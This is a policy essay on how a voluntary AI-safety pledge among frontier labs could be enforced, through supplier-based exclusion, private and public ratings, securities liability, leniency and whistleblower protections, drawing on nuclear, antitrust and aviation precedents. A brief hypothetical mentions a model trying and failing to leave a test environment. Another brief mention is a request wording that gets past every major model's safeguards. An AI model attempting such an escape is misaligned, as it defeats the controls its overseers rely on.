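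**Government contracts.** In 2026 the US government showed how quickly it can exclude a lab, although the lab had not broken a safety pledge. Anthropic's terms forbade using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates. On 26 February the company refused to drop these restrictions. On 3 March Pentagon head Pete Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products out of its systems within 180 days. That period would have ended on 2 September, three weeks before an appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

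Other customers also reacted. Anthropic said it soon lost $180 million in collapsed deals and that more than 100 business customers had expressed doubts, Tech Brew reports. Its finance chief thought the designation could cut 2026 revenue by hundreds of millions of dollars or by several billion, according to S&P Global. A company suing the government has reason to give high figures, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic still had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Microsoft, which had built Anthropic's products into services for the Pentagon, complained of urgent compliance costs. OpenAI benefited, making its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment, Fortune (2026) reports.

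The courts have since limited the penalty. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in August a judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law. She also blocked a government-wide ban and an order that would have stopped military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

Governments can also control access to the market. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the White House already decides when companies may release powerful models, which amounts to licensing without authority from Congress. Governments could use either power to enforce a safety pledge. But the Pentagon excluded a lab for keeping restrictions that the lab considered necessary for safety. The year before, it had given xAI a contract days after the company released Grok 4 without a safety report.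 Signatories therefore cannot count on a government to exclude a lab that their own panel finds at fault.

**App stores and insurance.** Apple and Google can remove an app within hours, as both did with Fortnite in August 2020 after the game's maker added its own payment system. Removal would hurt an AI lab less, because its users could open its website and its business customers do not use the app. Insurers have even less leverage over labs. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had at most about $300 million of cover for AI risks, an amount a rich lab could do without. Insurers have more influence over nuclear operators, whose premiums partly reflect safety ratings (see the next section).

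### How exclusion goes wrong

The members may need the offender too much to expel it. Executives of small brokerages have long suspected that size protects a firm even when the law firmly backs the enforcer. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) reports their private complaint that FINRA targets firms like theirs, which lack the resources or clout to fight back. These executives have a stake in the matter, so their complaint is weak evidence that large firms are treated leniently. Governments may also need the company they exclude. In Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the San Francisco judge points out that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after declaring it a risk. But Google did act against Symantec, which had issued a large share of the web's certificates, by giving everyone time to replace it.

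An offender may also want to be expelled, since a lab that lost its membership for breaking the 60-day waiting period would no longer have to observe it. FINRA avoids this problem because an expelled firm cannot trade, and the bourses avoid it because an expelled dealer has few people to trade with. Expulsion from a pledge among labs would not restrict a lab's business in this way unless suppliers took part, and most of the important suppliers have money at stake.

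Amazon and Google sell computing power to Anthropic and own shares in it, and Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. According to NEI Magazine, Nvidia's 2025 partnership with OpenAI combined an investment with a plan for 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. If one of these suppliers cut off a lab it had invested in, it would lose a customer and reduce the value of its shares in the lab. Some suppliers would also gain from hurting a lab because they compete with it. Google competes with every lab it supplies, and Nvidia has begun to build large models. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia released one with 550 billion parameters in June 2026, though it scored below a leading Chinese model. Suppliers with either conflict of interest should not decide whether a lab has committed a breach. An agreement among competitors to cut off another company may also be an illegal group boycott, which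 the section on competition law considers.

Withholding safety information harms people who had no part in the breach. Suppose a Forum member discovers a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards of every major model. If the members don't tell an expelled lab, attackers can keep using the technique on that lab's models and endanger the public. The expelled lab also has less reason to warn the members about vulnerabilities it finds.

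### Partial and temporary exclusion

A pledge can avoid much of this by suspending a lab's privileges but not its duties. The panel could suspend an offender's vote on new standards and its right to advertise itself as a signatory. The lab would still have to observe the waiting period, admit its evaluators and leave its deposit with the trustee. It would also keep sending and receiving warnings about threats. Suspending a vote is a mild penalty, but it matters more when the signatories are about to decide how to measure computing power or what counts as capabilities research.

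For a serious breach, suppliers could follow the Entrust method and stop new deliveries while existing services continue. Hospitals and businesses would keep the models they use, but the lab would grow more slowly than planned. The supplier would lose little if other buyers were waiting for the chips. Those buyers might include a competing lab that has not joined the commitments, so under the pledge suppliers should offer the chips first to customers that do not train frontier models.

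Google let Symantec keep selling certificates as long as another company ran the systems that issued them. A cloud provider could similarly keep serving an offending lab but start a new training run only after an outside evaluator had access to the run's logs. This suits a lab whose records were false or incomplete, because it restores the supervision that the lab evaded. The provider could enforce this condition only on chips that the lab rents. A lab with its own data centres would have to agree by contract, in advance, to give the evaluator control.

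Each lab could write these terms into its supply contracts when it joins the pledge. The supplier would then act on a ruling by the independent panel, without having to judge the lab itself. The clause would have to cover all the lab's large suppliers so that an offender could not move its orders from one to another, much as the bourses honour each other's expulsions. Suppliers would want protection from lawsuits in return. A lab with a choice of suppliers might refuse the clause, but the other labs would then know before signing the pledge that this penalty could not be used against it.

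Every suspension should have an end date and a condition that an auditor can check, such as 90 days and a complete set of logs, because a lab that expects to return has a reason to cooperate. FINRA can bar people permanently but more often suspends them temporarily, as it did to 1,700 individuals between 2020 and 2024. Full expulsion should be reserved for a lab that shuts out its evaluators or ignores the panel. Such a lab has already stopped keeping the pledge, so the other members lose little by expelling it, as long as the trustee still holds its deposit and the suppliers' restrictions continue after its membership ends.

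## Publishing breaches and ratings

A disclosure penalty is cheaper to impose than an exclusion, because no supplier has to turn away a customer and no member has to vote. Someone publishes the breach, and the harm comes from how other people react. The enforcer therefore cannot set the size of the penalty, or even be sure that there will be one. Publicity costs a lab something only if four steps all work:

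1. **Someone credible publishes.** The publisher must know the facts and gain nothing from the accusation. This fails if the lab controls the evidence or if the only accuser is a rival.
2. **An audience understands.** Most people can follow "it used the model on day 20 of a 60-day wait". Few can judge whether a safety case was adequate.
3. **The audience can act.** An engineer with another offer can resign. Businesses that depend on one lab's model cannot easily switch, and many of the people at risk are not the lab's customers at all.
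4. **The lab cares.** A lab that is short of engineers fears resignations, but one that expects to win the race within a year may not.

If each step had a 70% chance of working, independently of the others, publicity would hurt the lab only 24% of the time. For example, xAI kept its Pentagon contract despite public criticism over Grok 4's missing safety report.

A publisher can make disclosure more likely to work by choosing a small audience that already understands the subject and has power over the offender. American nuclear operators have done this since 1979.

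### How nuclear operators grade each other in private

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the utilities that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every operator has belonged to it since. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits this self-regulation with transforming the industry's safety standards. The title echoes Walter McCarthy, a utility chief executive who told his peers that each operator was a hostage of every other.

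INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes most of the system:

1. **Inspection.** A team that includes staff on loan from other utilities visits each plant and compares it with standards that often go beyond the law. In 2006 the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments.
2. **Grading.** The team reports its findings to the utility's chief executive in person, and INPO gives the plant an overall number. In the 1980s the scale ran from 1, the best, to 5.
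3. **Comparison.** Once a year the chief executives meet in a closed session and see a ranking from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.
4. **Pressure.** If a plant does not improve, INPO's head takes the matter to the utility's chief executive and then to its board. INPO can also suspend a member, but by 2007 it had never done so.

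The public does not see INPO's grades. Members promise not to pass the reports outside the company or use them for commercial advantage, so a plant manager can admit a problem without it appearing in the press. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists confidentiality among the reasons the system works, along with numerical grades, industry pressure and insurance rates.

Most operators insure their plants with a company they own together, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and have authorised it to read INPO's reports. A plant's private grade is one factor in its premium, as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* notes, and a suspended INPO member would have trouble getting insurance.

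### What happened at Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, resisted this pressure for years. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a January 1988 letter to the utility's board, which the utility's president forwarded to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator (Austin, 1988). INPO's inspectors found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later they graded the plant 5. The grade improved to 4 in late 1986. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. That September INPO graded it 5 again.

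Six General Electric engineers, not INPO, uncovered the sleeping. Philadelphia Electric had hired them to make the control room more professional. They complained to management, got nowhere and went to the NRC. The utility at first refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation. An INPO manager finally saw them in December and found an allegation that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time.

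In his letter, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and held senior management mainly responsible. He also asked the company to give copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin resigned about three weeks later, on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group.

Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to the involvement of top executives and tough private reviews rather than to federal authority or penalties. Peach Bottom suggests that federal authority mattered a good deal. The plant's problems had persisted through more than two years of private grades before the NRC closed it, and the board was already in crisis when it received Pate's letter. The NRC also publishes its own ratings, which place reactors in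 five categories, the last of which requires a shutdown. For 2025 the NRC placed five reactors in the second category and none in a worse one.

American plants have improved. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91% and most plants had no such shutdowns. INPO's share of the credit is unclear. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from NEI, the industry's trade association, also credits the utilities' own safety culture and a strong regulator. INPO's inspections did not prevent a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid to its thin inner lining.

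### Whether one lab's accident endangers the others

Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, explain why banks lack the nuclear operators' incentive to police each other. A government can close every reactor after one accident because other fuels can replace nuclear power, but it can't close every bank. Nuclear operators also had less to gain from taking risks, because regulators set their revenue.

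American law strengthens the nuclear operators' common interest. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, points out that under the Price-Anderson Act the operators in effect insure each other. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every operator must contribute, up to a maximum that is currently more than $150 million per reactor.

Frontier labs look more like banks. Governments and businesses increasingly depend on their models, and the winner of the race could gain enormously. After the hacks of summer 2026, California sued only OpenAI, although Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. One lab's trouble can even create an opportunity for a rival, as the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic did for OpenAI. A much worse accident might bring harsh regulation on all the labs, and their chief executives' calls for a slowdown suggest that some of them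 fear this. But a lab that expects the race to end soon may discount that risk.

Competition alone need not rule out an INPO for AI, since the nuclear operators kept sharing safety information after deregulation made some of them competitors. The labs could also use a contract to create some of the common interest they lack. If each of the Accord's six signatories agreed to pay up to $2 billion towards the damage if another signatory caused a catastrophe, each would have a financial reason to care about the others' safety grades. A shared insurer could charge badly graded labs more. The lab at fault should pay first, up to a high limit, or it would have less reason to be careful.

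### What public ratings have achieved elsewhere

Public disclosure can work even if rivals don't care about each other's safety, and it has had large effects in some industries. From 2009 the American workplace-safety regulator issued a press release whenever it proposed a fine above a cutoff of about $40,000. In 2020 the economist Matthew Johnson compared workplaces near those with fines just above the cutoff to workplaces near those with fines just below it. He found that a press release cut violations at nearby workplaces in the same industry by 73%, a reduction that would otherwise have taken 210 extra inspections.

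Disclosure can reduce violations even if customers cannot switch suppliers. American water suppliers must report contaminants and violations to their customers every year, and the larger ones must mail the report to each household. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead found in 2008 that the mailing requirement had reduced violations among larger suppliers in Massachusetts by 30% to 44%. Households could not change their supplier, but they could complain to local officials.

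Other results have held up less well. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, and Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie linked the grades to a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues traced that fall to the end of a salmonella outbreak and found no sign that the grades had reduced illness. Inspectors may also have been generous, since scores bunched at 90, the lowest score that earned an A.

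Some of the people and companies being rated changed the data used to rate them. New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery in the early 1990s. David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that hospitals and surgeons had responded by choosing healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton found that companies had reported large reductions in their factories' emissions of lead and nitric acid, but air monitors did not show matching declines.

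Labs could respond in the same ways. A lab graded on its number of incidents would have a reason to look less hard for them, and a lab graded on dangerous capabilities could run weaker tests. The workplace and water results are a better model for a pledge because they came from publishing specific violations of a fixed rule.

Reputation also matters more to some firms than to others. For *Motivating Management* (2005), Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan interviewed managers in the electroplating and chemical industries. They found that penalties worried small and medium-sized firms far more than large ones. Most chemical firms that were sensitive about their reputation did substantially more than they had to.

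### Public grades for AI labs

The best-known scorecard for labs is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The July edition grades nine companies, including all six signatories of the Accord except Nvidia.

| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Grade for safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
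| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D | F | D |

Seven outside experts read the evidence on 37 indicators and graded each company in six areas. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute averaged their grades without publishing the individual ones. One indicator covers the company's response to the Institute's survey. Another covers whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the Institute organised, so a company can lose marks partly for disagreeing with the Institute.

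eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. They do not establish breaches either. A customer who learns that OpenAI has slipped from C+ to C cannot tell whether it broke a promise, changed a policy or met stricter reviewers.

### What METR can publish

METR had much better access to the labs for its assessments, but readers can check less of the evidence. Anthropic's control over the published text also varied. For a September summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote the draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final wording. In the November assessment of Anthropic's research speed, described earlier, METR controlled the conclusions and Anthropic could only redact.

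The number of redactions is a poor measure of how much a report leaves out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found no specific redactions to comment on in Anthropic's February risk report, but that report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey.

An evaluator who reads both the public and the private version of a report can catch differences that outsiders would not find. In its public report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just under 2 and a factor above 2 described as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

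In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models in July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement was not false, but a pledge could deal with cases like this by requiring the evaluator to state whether the public version would mislead someone who had not seen the private one.

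### Whether bad publicity has cost a lab anything

Nobody appears to have measured how much a bad safety grade or an exposed breach hurts a lab's hiring, sales or valuation. The main argument that the harm is large is Amodei's account of recruits who tell other companies why they chose Anthropic. He calls such effects "very strong" and says they work best for the leading company, but gives no figures.

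Labs seem to pay some attention. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered the survey for the December 2025 edition of the Index. Five did so again for the July edition. In August, Anthropic also judged its own risks more harshly than it had in February. METR's criticism of the February report may have contributed, but the company's models had also become more capable.

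However, the Index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development, even though the Index was grading them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it.

Openness may even earn a lab some credit. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that for eleven months it had run contractors' conversations with its models, 133 million exchanges in all, without its bioweapon filters (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) found some of Anthropic's report alarming but was grateful that the company had disclosed more than it had to.

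A panel that calculates a penalty by the method described earlier should count the lab's loss from publicity as zero until better evidence exists. If customers or staff react, the lab will lose somewhat more than the panel intended.

### When a public statement becomes a legal risk

A lab that makes a false statement about safety can face a lawsuit even if no customer or employee reacts. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, and it does not have to prove intent. It has acted against companies that falsely claimed to follow Privacy Shield, a voluntary set of rules for moving personal data from Europe to the United States. A lab that advertised that it had signed a safety pledge while secretly breaking it would risk a similar case. But a first case usually ends in an order to stop,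 and large fines generally come only if the company disobeys. Facebook's $5 billion payment in 2019, for example, was for violating an earlier order.

State law can apply to statements outside advertisements. Nike publicly defended working conditions at its suppliers' factories, and in 2002 California's highest court allowed a false-advertising claim over those statements to go ahead. Nike settled for $1.5 million.

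Securities law protects investors, and its general anti-fraud rule covers share sales by private companies too. An investor who sues under that rule must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it. The rule for public offerings is stricter. People who bought the shares can recover losses from the company without proving intent if the registration document contains an important false statement or misleading omission. The legal protection for forecasts also does not apply to a first public offering. Anthropic has filed a registration document, so a sentence in it about keeping a safety pledge carries more legal risk than the same sentence in a blog post.

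Such claims led to costly settlements after two mining disasters. Massey Energy had told investors that safety was a priority and that its accident rate was better than the industry's. In April 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people, and a shareholder lawsuit later settled for $265 million. The Brazilian company Vale paid $55.9 million in 2023 to settle charges that it had misled investors about a dam that collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people. The Securities and Exchange Commission based its case partly on Vale's sustainability reports and alleged that the company had obtained false safety certificates from auditors.

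Both companies paid only after a disaster had exposed the problem. Investors can sue for losses, but a lab that secretly broke the waiting period might gain a lead and see its share price rise. Its shareholders would then have no loss to recover unless the breach became public and the price fell. Securities law therefore deters lying about a breach more effectively than it deters the breach itself.

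### Labs may promise less

Courts usually treat phrases such as "safety is our highest priority" as too vague to mislead anyone, whereas a promise to wait 60 days can be plainly false. More precise promises therefore carry more legal risk, so a cautious lawyer will advise a lab to be vague or say nothing.

Companies have reacted this way to scrutiny of their climate claims. South Pole, a consultancy that sells climate services, surveyed about 1,200 companies in 2022 and found that nearly a quarter of those with science-based targets did not plan to publicise them. Evidence about AI labs is less direct. The Future of Life Institute found that labs' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, but the labs that weakened their promises blamed competition rather than lawsuits.

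A shared pledge can prevent some of this because every signatory commits to the same wording, and none can soften it alone. The pledge should also require a statement every three months, signed by the chief executive, that lists each duty and the dates on which the lab did or did not comply. A missing statement would be a breach. The penalty for a false statement should be much larger than for an admitted lapse. Otherwise, a lab that has lapsed would do better by lying.

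The panel should publish each confirmed breach, naming the rule, the dates and the penalty, but only after it has ruled, because wrong accusations are hard to take back. It should keep broader safety grades private, as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) does, and send them to each lab's board, the other chief executives and any shared insurer. If a lab gets a poor grade two years in a row, the panel should also send the findings to the government, so that a regulator does not have to wait for engineers to come forward.

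## Get breaches reported: leniency and protection for staff

At Peach Bottom, contractors reported the sleeping operators after inspectors had missed them, and the Manchester City investigation began after a magazine published leaked emails. Serious breaches at a lab would often be discovered in the same way, because a few dozen employees may know things that no auditor has seen. But an employee who speaks up may lose their job, and a lab that confesses risks a penalty it might have avoided. Competition authorities have spent three decades trying to change these incentives, first for companies and more recently for individuals.

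### How cartel leniency works

The Antitrust Division of the US Justice Department adopted its current approach in 1993. A company goes through four steps:

1. **Marker.** A company that discovers it has taken part in a cartel asks the Division for a marker, which holds its place in the queue while it investigates.
2. **Report.** The company stops colluding and tells the Division what it knows. Since April 2022 it has also had to report promptly after discovering the crime, as JD Supra explains.
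3. **Cooperation.** It hands over documents, makes employees available to testify, and compensates victims.
4. **Immunity.** The company avoids a conviction and a fine, and so do the employees who cooperate.

Only one applicant per conspiracy can get this deal. The other members can plead guilty and bargain for lighter sentences.

The European Commission introduced its own leniency programme in 1996. The first company to supply enough evidence for a targeted inspection, or to prove the cartel, pays no fine. Companies that add significant evidence afterwards now get fixed reductions, which Mondaq lists as 30% to 50% for the next one, 20% to 30% for the one after that, and up to 20% for the rest. Applicants must cooperate fully and keep their application secret, and a company that has destroyed or falsified evidence gets no leniency, according to Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025). A company that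 coerced others into the cartel can get a reduction but not immunity, according to an EU paper for the OECD.

Leniency works in large part because companies race to report first. Let p be the chance that the authority convicts the cartel without help, and s the share of the penalty that a company still pays after reporting. If its partner stays silent, the company pays s of the full penalty if it reports and, on average, p of it if it keeps quiet. If its partner reports, a company that keeps quiet pays the full penalty. So when p is greater than s, reporting is cheaper whatever the partner does. Harrington's *Leniency Programs* describes this as turning the cartel's position into a prisoner's dilemma. The condition leaves out the profits that the company gives up when the cartel ends.

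Customer lawsuits raise s, the share of the full penalty that a company still pays after leniency. Suppose a company faces a $100 million fine and its customers have lost $60 million. US antitrust law normally lets them claim three times their loss, or $180 million, so the full penalty is $280 million. If leniency removed only the fine, s would be 180/280, or 64%. Since 2004, a company that gets leniency and helps the customers with their case has owed them only their actual loss, which lowers s to 60/280, or 21%. A company that puts its chance of conviction at 30% would report under the newer rule but not under the old one.

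### Whether leniency works

The Division received about one leniency application a year before 1993 and more than one a month in the years after. Nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden, so the increase does not show that cartels became less common.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tested this indirectly, using 20 years of US cartel charges to see how the number of discoveries changed after the reform. Better detection should produce a jump in discoveries. If leniency also discourages new cartels, discoveries should later drop below their old level, because there are fewer cartels to find. Miller found both changes. His model implies that the detection rate rose by about 60% and that the rate at which cartels formed fell by about as much. These estimates hold only if nothing else changed cartel behaviour at the same time. Steffen Brenner found no comparable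 effect from the EU's 1996 programme, but his data ended in 2003, soon after the Commission made immunity more certain.

In laboratory experiments, researchers can observe every cartel. In 2008 Jeroen Hinloopen and Adriaan Soetevent had groups of three people set prices repeatedly, with a chance to collude. Groups that could apply for leniency formed fewer cartels than groups that faced only fines, and their cartels broke up sooner. In 2012 Maria Bigoni and colleagues compared fines, leniency and rewards for reporting. Fines alone reduced the number of cartels but raised prices in those that formed, because players punished anyone who broke the agreement by reporting the cartel, even though they were fined too. Leniency deterred more cartels than fines alone, but those that still formed were more stable. With rewards, prices fell to the competitive level.

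In a 2015 experiment, Bigoni and colleagues found that when leniency was available, a high fine deterred cartels even if the authority had no chance of discovering them by itself. Players mainly feared that their partners would report them. This is the strongest result in favour of leniency, but it applies only to offenders with partners.

Leniency applications have since declined, falling by more than half in the years after 2015 across the countries that report figures to the OECD. *The Decline and Fall of the Leniency Programme in Europe* (2018) describes the fall at the European Commission, and JD Supra describes a similar one in the United States. One likely cause is damages claims, which a 2014 EU directive made easier to bring. Clifford Chance's *DOJ Antitrust Division Updates Leniency Policy* (2022) points to the burdens and uncertainties that applicants face. A company may also have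 to apply in a dozen countries at once. Part of the decline could also be due to fewer companies colluding.

Leniency also depends on investigators finding breaches on their own. Leslie Marx and colleagues estimated in 2015 that 80% to 90% of US leniency applications arrived after the Antitrust Division had already opened an investigation, so most companies that confess apparently do so when they expect to be caught.

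### Rewards for individuals

In July 2025 the Antitrust Division began paying individuals for information, which Parker Poe (2026) links to the reported decline in leniency applications. If the information leads to criminal fines of at least $1 million, the informant can receive 15% to 30% of the fines. The Justice Department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment* announced the first reward in January 2026. The reward was $1 million for information about bid rigging at an online used-car auction company, which agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine.

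In *Acting Deputy Assistant Attorney General Daniel Glad Delivers Keynote* (2026), the head of the Division's criminal work told cartel lawyers that tips had surged but gave no number. He described a new race, "insider versus company", in which an employee may go to the government while the company spends months deliberating. It is too early to tell whether the programme has deterred any cartels.

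King & Spalding's *The Antitrust Division's New Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026), by a former official who helped launch the program, explains two rules that matter for labs. If an employee first reports inside the company and then goes to the Division within 120 days, the Division treats their report as made on the date of the internal one. But once the company has a leniency marker, its employees will probably lose their chance of a reward.

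Older evidence suggests that financial rewards encourage employees to report wrongdoing. In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where federal law often pays informants a share of what the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways too. Most of the employees the researchers could identify said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed.

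An informant may wait years for a reward based on a fine. In October the Justice Department (2026) announced a separate programme for tips about fraud, which pays $10,000 to $30,000 as soon as a tip leads to criminal charges. The informant remains eligible for more later.

### Why a broken safety pledge is different

Leniency for cartel members is meant to break up their agreement, and the European Commission counts the distrust it creates among them as an advantage. But a safety pledge needs its members to trust each other, so rewarding labs for accusing their rivals would damage the pledge even when the accusations were true.

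A lab that cuts its waiting period short also acts alone, so it has no partner that might report first. With full immunity, the lab would keep its head start and there would be nobody to punish.

Some breaches do need a partner. A lab might pay another company to generate training data off its books, or persuade an auditor to sign a false report. Cartel rules could apply to these cases almost unchanged, with the first participant to report getting a large reduction in its penalty and the other getting none. The EU's rule on coercion should also be copied, so that a large lab cannot pressure a small supplier into helping and then claim the reduction by confessing first.

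In other cases, the likely informants are the lab's own staff, its contractors and evaluators, and the cloud companies that can see when its chips are busy. Because any of them could report a breach, they can put pressure on the lab to confess, as a partner would in a cartel. A lab has a good reason to report itself promptly if it knows that any of 50 engineers could report it first.

### How large a discount can be

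Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that an enforcer can let offenders who report themselves pay slightly less than the penalty they would face on average if they stayed silent. This barely weakens deterrence and saves the cost of finding them. For labs, the discount must also be small enough that a lab can never profit from planning a breach and then confessing.

The earlier rate of 2.5 days lost for each day gained only just cancels the expected gain, so it is too low to allow a useful discount for reporting. If the rate is three instead and a lab has used a new model 40 days early, the full penalty is 120 days. With a 50% chance of detection and an 80% chance that the penalty then takes effect, a lab that doesn't report its breach expects to lose 120 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 48 days.

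If a lab reports itself, the delay starts at once and is certain to take effect. The lab therefore loses less by reporting than by staying silent if the reduced penalty is under 48 days. But if the penalty is under 40 days, a lab can gain by breaking the pledge on purpose and reporting itself. The reduced penalty therefore has to be between 40 and 48 days, a discount of 60% to 67%.

| Detection probability | Expected loss from silence | Smallest discount that makes reporting worthwhile | Largest discount that does not invite breaches |
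|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24 days | 80% | 67% |
| 50% | 48 days | 60% | 67% |
| 70% | 67 days | 44% | 67% |
| 90% | 86 days | 28% | 67% |

At a 25% chance of detection, no discount meets both conditions, because even the full penalty is too small to deter the breach. Better detection widens the range of discounts that work. If protecting informants raised the chance of detection from 50% to 70%, the panel could cut the discount to 50%, and labs would still do better by reporting.

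The discount for confessing must end as soon as an auditor begins to investigate or an employee reports the breach to the panel. This deadline matters as much as the size of the discount. Suppose the reduced penalty is 44 days, and a lab can still claim it after an auditor starts asking questions. The lab can then breach, say nothing and confess only if questioned. If the chance of being questioned is 50%, it expects to lose 22 days for a gain of 40. Ending the discount earlier makes waiting unsafe, since an employee may already have reported the breach without the lab knowing.

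The US Environmental Protection Agency has offered a discount on similar terms since 1995. A company that finds a violation through its own checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the fine, but the agency may still recover what the company gained by the violation. A pledge could set these conditions:

- The lab reports within seven days of a manager or compliance officer learning of the breach.
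- It gives the evaluators complete logs and access to the staff involved.
- It has not broken the same duty in the past three years.
- Nobody in management concealed the breach, altered records or discouraged an employee from reporting it.

A lab that fails any of these conditions should pay the full penalty.

### A separate channel for near misses

A discount still leaves a penalty, so it will not persuade anyone to report a mistake that did no harm. Aviation handles such mistakes differently. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew of the plane that crashed.

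The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot files a report within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspension for an inadvertent violation, provided it involved no crime or accident and the pilot has had no violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still investigate the event using other evidence. The system has collected more than two million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports are better for identifying kinds of danger than for measuring how often each occurs.

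Labs could report near misses to a body with no role in penalties. An engineer might report that an access control stopped a scheduled job from launching a new model on day 20 of a 60-day wait, or that a model tried and failed to leave a test environment. The body would circulate the lesson without naming the lab. The panel could not use the report as evidence, but it could use logs it obtained elsewhere. Deliberate breaches would get no protection, because otherwise a lab could file a report to hide one.

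State and EU reporting duties do not fill this gap. METR (2026) summarises the deadlines for serious incidents: usually 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois from January, and 2 to 15 days under the EU's code of practice. Most of these duties concern events that have already caused harm, and a company that misses a deadline can face penalties.

### What protects AI staff now

Protection from retaliation depends on where an employee works, what the report is about and who receives it.

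| Law | Who it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California, including SB 53 | Staff responsible for assessing or managing risk; all employees if they report a violation of law | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 or another law |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Staff responsible for the risk of critical incidents; all employees if they report a violation of the AI law | Much the same as in California |
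| New York, general labour law | Employees, former employees and many contractors | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| EU, Whistleblowing Directive | Workers whose contracts fall under EU law | Violations of EU law, including the AI Act |
| US federal law | Nobody specifically for AI safety | Only the kinds of wrongdoing that other laws cover, such as securities fraud |

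*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed who qualifies for protection. Illinois may protect more disclosures. One of its provisions does not specify who must receive the report, so METR thinks it could cover employees who go to the press.

None of these laws clearly protects an engineer who reports that a lab has broken a voluntary waiting period. The breach may be legal, and the engineer may not be able to point to a specific danger from a model used on day 20. But if the lab had copied the pledge into its published safety framework, the same breach could violate SB 53, and any California employee who reported it to the state would be protected.

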